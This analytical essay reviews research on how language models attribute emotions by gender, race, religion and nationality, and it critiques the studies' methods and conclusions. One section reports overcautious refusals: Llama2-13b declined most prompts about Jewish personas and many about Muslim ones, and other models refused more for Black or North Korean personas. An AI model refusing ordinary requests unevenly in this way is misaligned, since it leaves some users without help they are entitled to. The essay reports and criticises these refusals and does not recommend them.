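Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that the models' answers come from stereotypes and not from differences in what men and women actually feel. The survey cannot fully support this. Its designers asked people for an event to match each emotion, so every emotion has almost the same number of events. Kamruzzaman and colleagues report counts from 1,093 for guilt to 1,096 for anger, sadness and two others. These counts therefore don't measure how often men and women get angry. The men and women also described different events, so the survey does not show whether they would react differently to the same one.

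It does show that the model's errors differ by gender. If a system fails to recognise a woman's anger, it serves her badly, regardless of what women feel on average.

The paper does not discuss how requiring a single answer can exaggerate a real difference between women and men. Suppose that after a serious argument 55 percent of men feel mainly anger and 45 percent mainly sadness, and that the figures are reversed for women. A system that had these figures and had to give a single answer would be right most often if it answered "anger" for every man and "sadness" for every woman. Its answers would then differ completely by gender, although the rates differ by only ten percentage points.

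The team asked for one emotion and set the models to give their most probable answer. The fivefold gap in Llama2-70b may therefore come from an association between men and anger inside the model that is much weaker than the gap suggests. The team write that models "severely amplify" the differences between men and women. That may well be true of the answers people would receive, but the survey did not measure the differences in humans, so it cannot show how much the models amplify them.

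Some evidence suggests that language models' associations between gender and emotion partly reflect how women and men express emotion. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o guessed whether women or men had written a set of reviews. At first it guessed "woman" for nearly all of them. When primed to consider emotion, it guessed "woman" for 86 percent of the women's reviews and 62 percent of the men's, and its accuracy rose from about chance to 62 percent. It still misidentified most of the men, and a man who writes little about his sadness may be as sad as someone who writes more about it.

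The prompts are another possible source of the pattern. One wording told the model to answer "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity", and another said it was critical to stay true to the characteristics of the role. An actor given these instructions and told only that the character was "a woman" might well fall back on clichés. The experiment also had no condition without a persona, so it can't show whether the models' ordinary answers were closer to those for men or for women.

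Role-play cannot be the whole explanation, though. In their later study of race, Kamruzzaman and colleagues asked four other models what a person of a given race and gender would feel, without having them role-play that person. The models still attributed more anger to men and more fear to women.

### When gender is in the background

Both of those experiments name the person's gender in the question. In ordinary use, it is more likely to come up in passing. Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to this in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*. They took 1,000 captions describing people in photographs and made a second version of each with the gender swapped. They then asked six models, including GPT-5 mini, which of 26 emotions the person was feeling, and allowed them to choose several.

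The researchers tested each emotion separately in each model, which gave 155 usable comparisons. Only four showed a statistically significant difference between men and women, and none of these involved anger or sadness. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about eight. Herbert and colleagues conclude that most of the six models are biased for at least one emotion, but by their own figures only three are, and the results give little reason to think that even those three are biased.

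Their test could have missed changes that cancel each other out, because it compares the totals for men and women rather than each caption with its swapped version. Still, the contrast with *Angry Men, Sad Women* is striking. One plausible reason is that a model that can list both anger and sadness does not have to choose between them.

The same researchers tried to reduce bias in a Mistral model. Telling it to disregard any gender bias did not help. Showing it two matching examples, one about a woman and one about a man, raised the number of emotions with a significant difference from one to five. They then trained it further on 100 captions, each in a male and a female version with identical labels, and no significant differences remained. Since there was only one to begin with, this is only weak evidence that the method would remove a large bias.

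Models can also treat men and women differently when the person's gender isn't given. In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) studied 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a platform where people write about their feelings and tag each post with their mood, so the labels come from the writers and not from annotators. They counted how often a program classified a negative post as positive, or the reverse. All the programs they tested, from simple word lists to language models, made more of these errors on men's posts, although privacy rules kept them from testing the large commercial models.

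People have the same difficulty. In a smaller set of 1,001 event descriptions, human annotators chose the wrong emotion 27.8 percent of the time for texts by men and 23.6 percent for texts by women. Men may write about their feelings in a way that is harder to read. The gap was smallest for posts tagged "annoyed", "frustrated" and "angry", and among the largest for "lonely". A service that scans posts for signs of distress could therefore miss loneliness in men while detecting their irritation.

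### Blame, stories and pictures

Language models attribute less anger to women, but they may take women's grievances more seriously than men's. In *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) took 11,270 conflicts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and changed the gender of the writer or of the other person. Most of the models' verdicts stayed the same, but those that changed consistently favoured women. When the other person was a woman, the odds that a model blamed the writer were 2.7 to 9.2 times as high.

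Models can therefore be more likely to judge that a woman has been wronged but less likely to attribute anger to her. The two results are compatible if models tend to treat women as people who need protection. Sharma and colleagues' exploratory tests suggest this, since the other person's gender also affected judgements about sympathy, harm and protection. But it remains a conjecture because no study has yet asked the same models both questions about the same events.

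Stereotypes about emotion also affect what models write. Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, collected 148,082 children's stories from five models. Many of the stories were requested with traits that psychologists list as stereotypes of women, such as "over-emotional", or of men, such as "emotionally suppressed". The researchers counted male and female words and found that the stories shifted toward the stereotype 60.1 percent of the time, where chance would give 50. GPT-4o's stories did so 64.7 percent of the time, and the smallest model's did so no more often than chance. The count does not show which character was over-emotional, so a story about a calm girl and her over-emotional brother could count as female.

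Image generators follow the stereotype for anger but not for sadness or fear. According to *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), asking for an angry, sad or frightened face makes the result more likely to be male, although people associate sadness and fear more with women.

### What nobody has tested yet

*Angry Men, Sad Women* used only English, and the team expect stereotypes to vary between languages and cultures. Other researchers studied the question for Bangla the same year, in *An Empirical Study of Gendered Stereotypes in Emotional Attributes for Bangla*.

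Apparently no one has published tests of how models released in 2026 assign emotions to women and men. GPT-5 mini, from 2025, showed no significant differences in the caption study, but that study found almost none in the older models either, so it cannot show whether newer models have improved. To find out, someone would have to give current models the original events and prompts, add a condition without a persona, and record each emotion's probability as well as which one came first.

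## Religion, race and the line between stereotype and reasonable expectation

Religions openly teach their members what to feel, whereas the expectation that women will be sad where men are angry is mostly unwritten. The Toraja, a people of southern Indonesia, keep the embalmed bodies of relatives at home for months or years before burial. For the family, this is a joyful time with someone they love, though an outsider might expect them to feel disgust. *Divine LLaMAs* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024), which Alba Curry co-wrote, uses this example to argue that religions cultivate particular emotions because they prescribe values.

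A system would need information about the custom to read the family correctly, but if it treated every Torajan as joyful, it would misread a daughter who was not. It is hard to say when an expectation based on what a community teaches becomes a stereotype.

### The emotions models gave to believers

The team reused the events and prompts from their study of gender. They told seven models (three sizes of Llama 2, two of Llama 3, Mistral-7b and GPT-4o) to answer as one of 19 personas. Eighteen were devout, practising or "cultural" Buddhists, Catholics, Hindus, Jews, Muslims and Protestants, and one was not religious. Cultural members identify with the heritage but do not practise. The models gave about 3.03 million answers.

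All seven models associated Buddhists with compassion. GPT-4o gave similar answers for the other religions, but it gave compassion in about half of its answers for devout Buddhists. Compassion was not among the seven emotions the survey covered.

Llama 2's answers for Hindus were often *ahimsa*, the principle of non-violence, or *dharma*, a set of guiding principles for an ethical life, though neither is an emotion. Llama 3's were mostly *krodha*, a Sanskrit word for wrath. The smaller Llama 3 model gave *kvetch*, a Yiddish word for complaining, especially about trivial things, for Jews and *khushu*, a state of humility before God, for Muslims. Neither word was among the larger Llama 3 model's 25 most common answers, so both seem specific to the smaller one.

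The team conclude that models portray Christianity with more nuance than Hinduism or Buddhism. Their explanations of particular differences are less convincing. Llama 2 attributed sorrow to Catholics much more often than to Protestants. The team link this difference to the Catholic emphasis on confession and to the Protestant doctrine that faith alone absolves a person of sin. If that were the reason, the model should also attribute less guilt to Protestants. Yet the smallest Llama 2 model attributed guilt to devout and cultural Protestants at least twice as often as to their Catholic counterparts.

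### Typecasting or an educated guess

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues admit that a stereotype is hard to separate from a fair inference when a religion tells people what to feel. Compassion, for example, is central to Buddhism. They judge a model by whether it covers the range of emotions a religion values or fixes on one of them. Buddhism values its four "Immeasurables" (love, compassion, joy and equanimity) equally, but the team found that models seldom gave any except compassion, even for events that the others would have suited better. Hinduism discourages *krodha* (anger) and values contentment and bliss, which the models rarely produced. The team also point out that the Llama models went from non-violence to its opposite between versions, which they call typecasting.

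In the team's detailed counts, Llama2-13b attributed equanimity to Buddhists more than 13,000 times, or for about a fifth of the prompts, so it did better on the test than the team's summary suggests. Llama2-70b attributed shame to practising and devout Buddhists about as often as compassion, which hardly fits the stereotype of the serene Buddhist. *Krodh* is an ordinary Hindi word for anger, so Llama 3 may sometimes have been translating "anger" rather than attributing a special kind of wrath to Hindus.

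One way to detect translation is to check which emotions a model gave the non-religious persona for the same events, as the team did for two Arabic words. Where Llama3-8b gave practising Muslims *khawf*, a fear mixed with awe of God, it mostly gave the non-religious persona fear or anxiety, so the emotion was similar and only the word differed. Where it gave Muslims *khushu*, or humility, it often gave the non-religious persona frustration or sadness. The Muslim persona got humility in place of a grievance or a loss, much as the models in the gender study gave women sadness in place of anger.

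Llama3-8b also misused religious terms and quotations. It predicted that a practising Jew whose friends had betrayed him would feel *kavod*, which it defined as a kind of shame, although the word means honour. For a devout Jew, it misquoted Proverbs 27:10 as "A friend is a shelter from the storm".

Even a model that passed the test could be unfair to individual believers. A model that gave all four Immeasurables equally often would have a balanced picture of Buddhism but could still tell a grieving Buddhist that he felt equanimity. The test compares a model's answers with doctrine, which describes what people should feel. The team warn against using religious frameworks to stereotype individuals, whose emotional experience they call "uniquely personal".

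### Refusing to answer for Jews and Muslims

Some models often refused to answer. Llama2-13b refused 55.61 percent of the prompts for Jewish personas and 31.75 percent of those for Muslim personas. It refused between 6 and 9 percent for Protestants, Hindus and Catholics, and almost none for the non-religious persona. Llama3-8b refused fewer than 8 percent of the prompts for Jews and Muslims, Llama3-70b and Mistral refused almost none, and GPT-4o refused none.

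The team say that these refusals stigmatise Judaism and Islam, and they blame a research literature that discusses the two religions mainly in connection with hate speech. They did not test this explanation. Meta's safety training of its Llama models seems a more direct cause, since other companies' models presumably learned from similar texts and answered anyway. Meta's engineers may well have wanted to prevent antisemitic and Islamophobic replies. But if a Jewish user had asked Llama2-13b for a Jewish perspective on her grandmother's death, it could easily have apologised instead of answering, while it would usually have answered a Catholic who asked for a Catholic one.

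### Race in words and in faces

In a study of race that Curry also co-wrote, Kamruzzaman and colleagues argue that race and gender, unlike culture or religion, "do not determine one's emotional landscape". If so, no doctrine could justify a model's attributing different emotions to people of different races.

The team tested four open models that can process both images and text. They used 2,100 events from the same survey and 400 photographs of neutral faces, 100 each of people who identified as Asian, Black, Latin or White. Each prompt stated the person's race and gender in words, showed a face, or did both. About 28.9 million of the planned 30.24 million answers remained after the team removed refusals and answers longer than one word.

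When the prompt gave race in words, the models attributed anger to Black people about 34,300 times and to Asian people about 24,600 times. They attributed shame most often to Asian people, and guilt to White people about 20,000 times, compared with 13,800 for Latin people. The models attributed anger to Black people about 40 percent more often than to Asian people, but the team do not report how many answers each count comes from, so the counts don't show how often the models expected a Black person to be angry.

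The differences shrank when the models were given only a face, although they still attributed the most anger to Black people. When asked to name each person's race, the models were right 77 percent of the time. The team infer that the models can recognise race in a face but that it mostly does not affect the emotion they attribute. That inference may be too generous, because a model that can name someone's race on request may not register it when the question is about something else. Its mistakes about the other 23 percent would also blur any differences between the groups.

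Among Black faces, the models attributed the most anger to those with the darkest skin and the least to those with the lightest, for both women and men. Each shade included only 16 or 17 women and as many men, so other features of those faces may explain part of the difference.

Newer evidence suggests that the association with anger is widespread and does not depend on an explicit label. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, had 19 models rate short texts. Eighteen rated texts as more aggressive when the texts contained names associated with Black people. All 19 judged the same sentence to be angrier in African American Vernacular English than in standard American English. The models were rating a person's words rather than guessing how a stranger would feel about an event.

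### Guilt and shame

Kamruzzaman and colleagues think it matters a great deal whether a model chooses guilt or shame, though both are painful emotions about oneself. Guilt is about an act. Someone who feels guilty for shouting at a friend thinks she did something wrong, and she can apologise without thinking less of herself. If she is ashamed, she thinks she shouted because she is a bad person.

On this view, a model that associates Asian people with shame portrays them as quick to question their own worth, whereas an angry person would defend it. Models associate Asian people with shame and not with anger, and both patterns therefore reflect the same stereotype that Asian people are meek.

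Two explanations the team collected show how this can work. Both concern a man who had been misunderstood for two years by someone he knew well. LLaVA-13B attributed anger to a Black man and Gemma3-12B attributed shame to an Asian man, and they gave almost word for word the same reason, that he has to deal with systemic injustices and microaggressions every day. The explanations came from different models, so this is not a controlled comparison. But unjust treatment is a reason to be angry at other people, and it is hard to see why it would make the Asian man ashamed of himself.

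The team's explanation of White guilt is weaker. They suggest that it reflects stories about privilege and colonialism, and note that only some of the models show it. But most of the events involve everyday matters such as friends, family and work, so for the explanation to hold, the models would have to be applying a very general association.

### When race or gender should make a difference

Kamruzzaman and colleagues state that a fair model should not change the emotion it attributes based on race, skin tone or gender unless these matter to the emotional content of the event. This standard is easy to test and seems right for an event like a two-year misunderstanding.

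It is harder to say when race does matter. The team replaced two events in their sample that mentioned race, one of them a television report from South Africa in which a policeman attacked Black people with a whip. This avoided a confound, but it also removed the cases in which a fair model might have to give different answers. Race can also matter in events that don't mention it, such as "A police officer stopped my car." A Black American driver may have reasons for fear that a White driver lacks, and a model that always ignored race would miss them.

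The standard is also hard to reconcile with Curry's view that social norms govern emotions. Norms like those for women's anger in early China probably sometimes influenced what women felt. *Divine LLaMAs* itself lists gender and age, along with religion and country of origin, among the factors with which emotional experience varies. Kamruzzaman and colleagues could rightly reply that gender may influence emotions without determining them, but religion does not determine them either.

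A better reason to treat the two differently is that a devout Buddhist has usually accepted compassion as an ideal and may be glad if someone expects it of her, while a woman whom others expect to be sad may not have accepted that norm. If a model predicts sadness because society expects it, the model adds to the pressure on her to comply, which is close to what Curry calls tradition policing. This also suggests that a model should be more cautious with "cultural" members of a religion, who may have inherited its norms without endorsing them.

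Other researchers have tried to test for both kinds of mistake. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) introduced benchmarks for situations in which a model should recognise differences between groups. It separates descriptive questions, which have a factual answer, from normative ones, which depend on values. A follow-up, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), tested ten models on the normative questions, scoring them on whether they recognise when group membership should matter and whether they can tell those cases from ones that call for equal treatment. A similar test for emotions could check whether a model takes a person's religion into account when the event is breaking a religious fast but ignores it when the event is, for example, missing a bus.

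### Matching what people report

Mahammed Kamruzzaman also led a study of nationality, without Curry, that uses a different standard. *From Anger to Joy* (Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues, 2025) holds that a model's answers should match what people in a community report, without assuming that they all feel the same. By this standard, a model's answers can rightly change with nationality, as long as real people's answers change in the same way.

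When given personas from 110 countries, four models attributed shame more often to people from the Asia-Pacific region, and fear and joy more often to Africans. Asked about a heated discussion with a spouse over a new house, Llama3.2-3B chose shame for a Chinese persona, frustration for an Indian one and anxiety for an American one. It justified the shame by appealing to Confucian harmony, an idea that might appear in a textbook on Chinese culture but may have little to do with how a particular couple argues.

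For 16 countries, the team could compare the models' answers with the emotions that survey respondents had reported. The models recognised joy 85 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the country. They recognised anger 33 percent of the time for Sweden and up to 66 percent for Malawi, and shame 20 percent of the time for Australia and the United States and up to 65 percent for Malawi. These results give little reason to trust a model's predictions about when Swedes feel angry. They do not prove that naming a nationality made the models less accurate, because the models might do just as badly on anger and shame when no country is named.

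Matching would also give wrong answers for some people even with better data. Even if most people in a country really do report shame after an argument, a model that always answered "shame" would be wrong about everyone who was angry. To reflect the variety the team ask for, the model would have to give a range of likely emotions or find out more about the person.

### Describing a norm without applying it

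A model can avoid much of this difficulty by talking about the tradition instead of the person. It can tell a Buddhist user that "many Buddhist teachers recommend compassion for someone who has hurt you," which describes a norm, rather than "as a Buddhist, you must feel compassion," which applies the norm to her when she may be furious. The first statement can be true whatever she feels, and it leaves her free to accept the advice, reject it or explain that her own teacher disagrees.

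This helps only if the description is accurate. *JaleesBench* (2026), a test of AI assistants as spiritual company, cites an evaluation of Islamic legal knowledge in which the best model was right 68 percent of the time. Timing matters too, because telling an angry woman right away that her religion discourages anger may silence her, even if the description is accurate.

Current models seem more likely to leave religion out. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, asked 27 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 150 everyday ethical questions. The models mentioned religion in about 8 percent of their answers. The researchers, most of them at religious universities, chose the questions from a larger set. They surveyed 1,125 Americans about that set and kept the questions with the widest gap between what people expected and what models did,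 so the 8 percent is not an estimate for ethical questions in general.

They argue that models are less likely to bring up religion in response to practical troubles such as grief than in response to abstract questions. Their own results on this are mixed. According to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith*, models mentioned religion in 16 percent of answers about grief and loss, the top of the range it reports, and in 5 percent of answers about ethics, such as whether it is acceptable to lie to friends.

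Wingate and colleagues give an example about guilt, in which a user thinks he made a lot of mistakes in the past year and asks what to do. GPT-5.4 told him to list them, fix what he could and apologise to the people he had hurt, but did not mention confession, repentance or absolution. The researchers do not want models to assume that a user is religious. They suggest offering religious resources as one possible path, or asking whether the user would like religious advice. Asking seems the better choice when the user is upset, because it does not tell him what he ought to feel.

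When religion does come up, models treat faiths differently. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, told 20 models that a lifelong member of one group felt drawn to another, covering every pairing of 14 groups in both directions. On average, the models were more encouraging about joining Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism than about leaving them, and the reverse was true of atheism, agnosticism and the Jehovah's Witnesses. The researchers do not assume that every asymmetry is a bias, since religions differ in how much they demand of members and how open they are to converts. The models also disagreed with one another. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured Buddhism, while GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 disfavoured it.

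*From Language to Country to Valence* (Sun, 2026) tested six models on Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German. Every model's choices were more lopsided for religion than for gender or race in all four languages. None of these 2026 studies tested which emotions models attribute to believers, so they do not show whether current models still attribute compassion to Buddhists by default.

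### When a model should decline

Kamruzzaman and colleagues think that models sometimes refuse "for all the right reasons". When Gemma3-12B was shown a photograph of a Black woman and told that someone had misunderstood her for two years, it replied that it could not determine her emotion from her image because emotional experiences are deeply personal. That is true of anyone, but when a text prompt described a White woman in the same situation, the model answered that she would feel betrayed.

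The team report that all four models refused most often for Black people, but their breakdown by race may be an estimate. Black people account for almost exactly 40 percent of the refusals in each of the twelve combinations of model and prompt type, and real counts from four different models are unlikely to be so even. The nationality study has clearer examples of refusals that have nothing to do with respect for the individual. Llama3.2-3B sometimes refused to say what a North Korean would feel on getting into a crowded bus, or when his father came home after a long illness.

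A model has good reason to decline when it is asked what a particular person feels and has only a group label or a photograph. Usually it has more information. In these experiments it is also given the event, and most people would understand why someone might feel hurt or angry after a two-year misunderstanding. A model can say so, add that this woman's own reaction is unknown, and give the same answer whatever her race. If she has already written that she is furious, the model does not need to guess, and refusing to name her anger would be another way of not taking it seriously.
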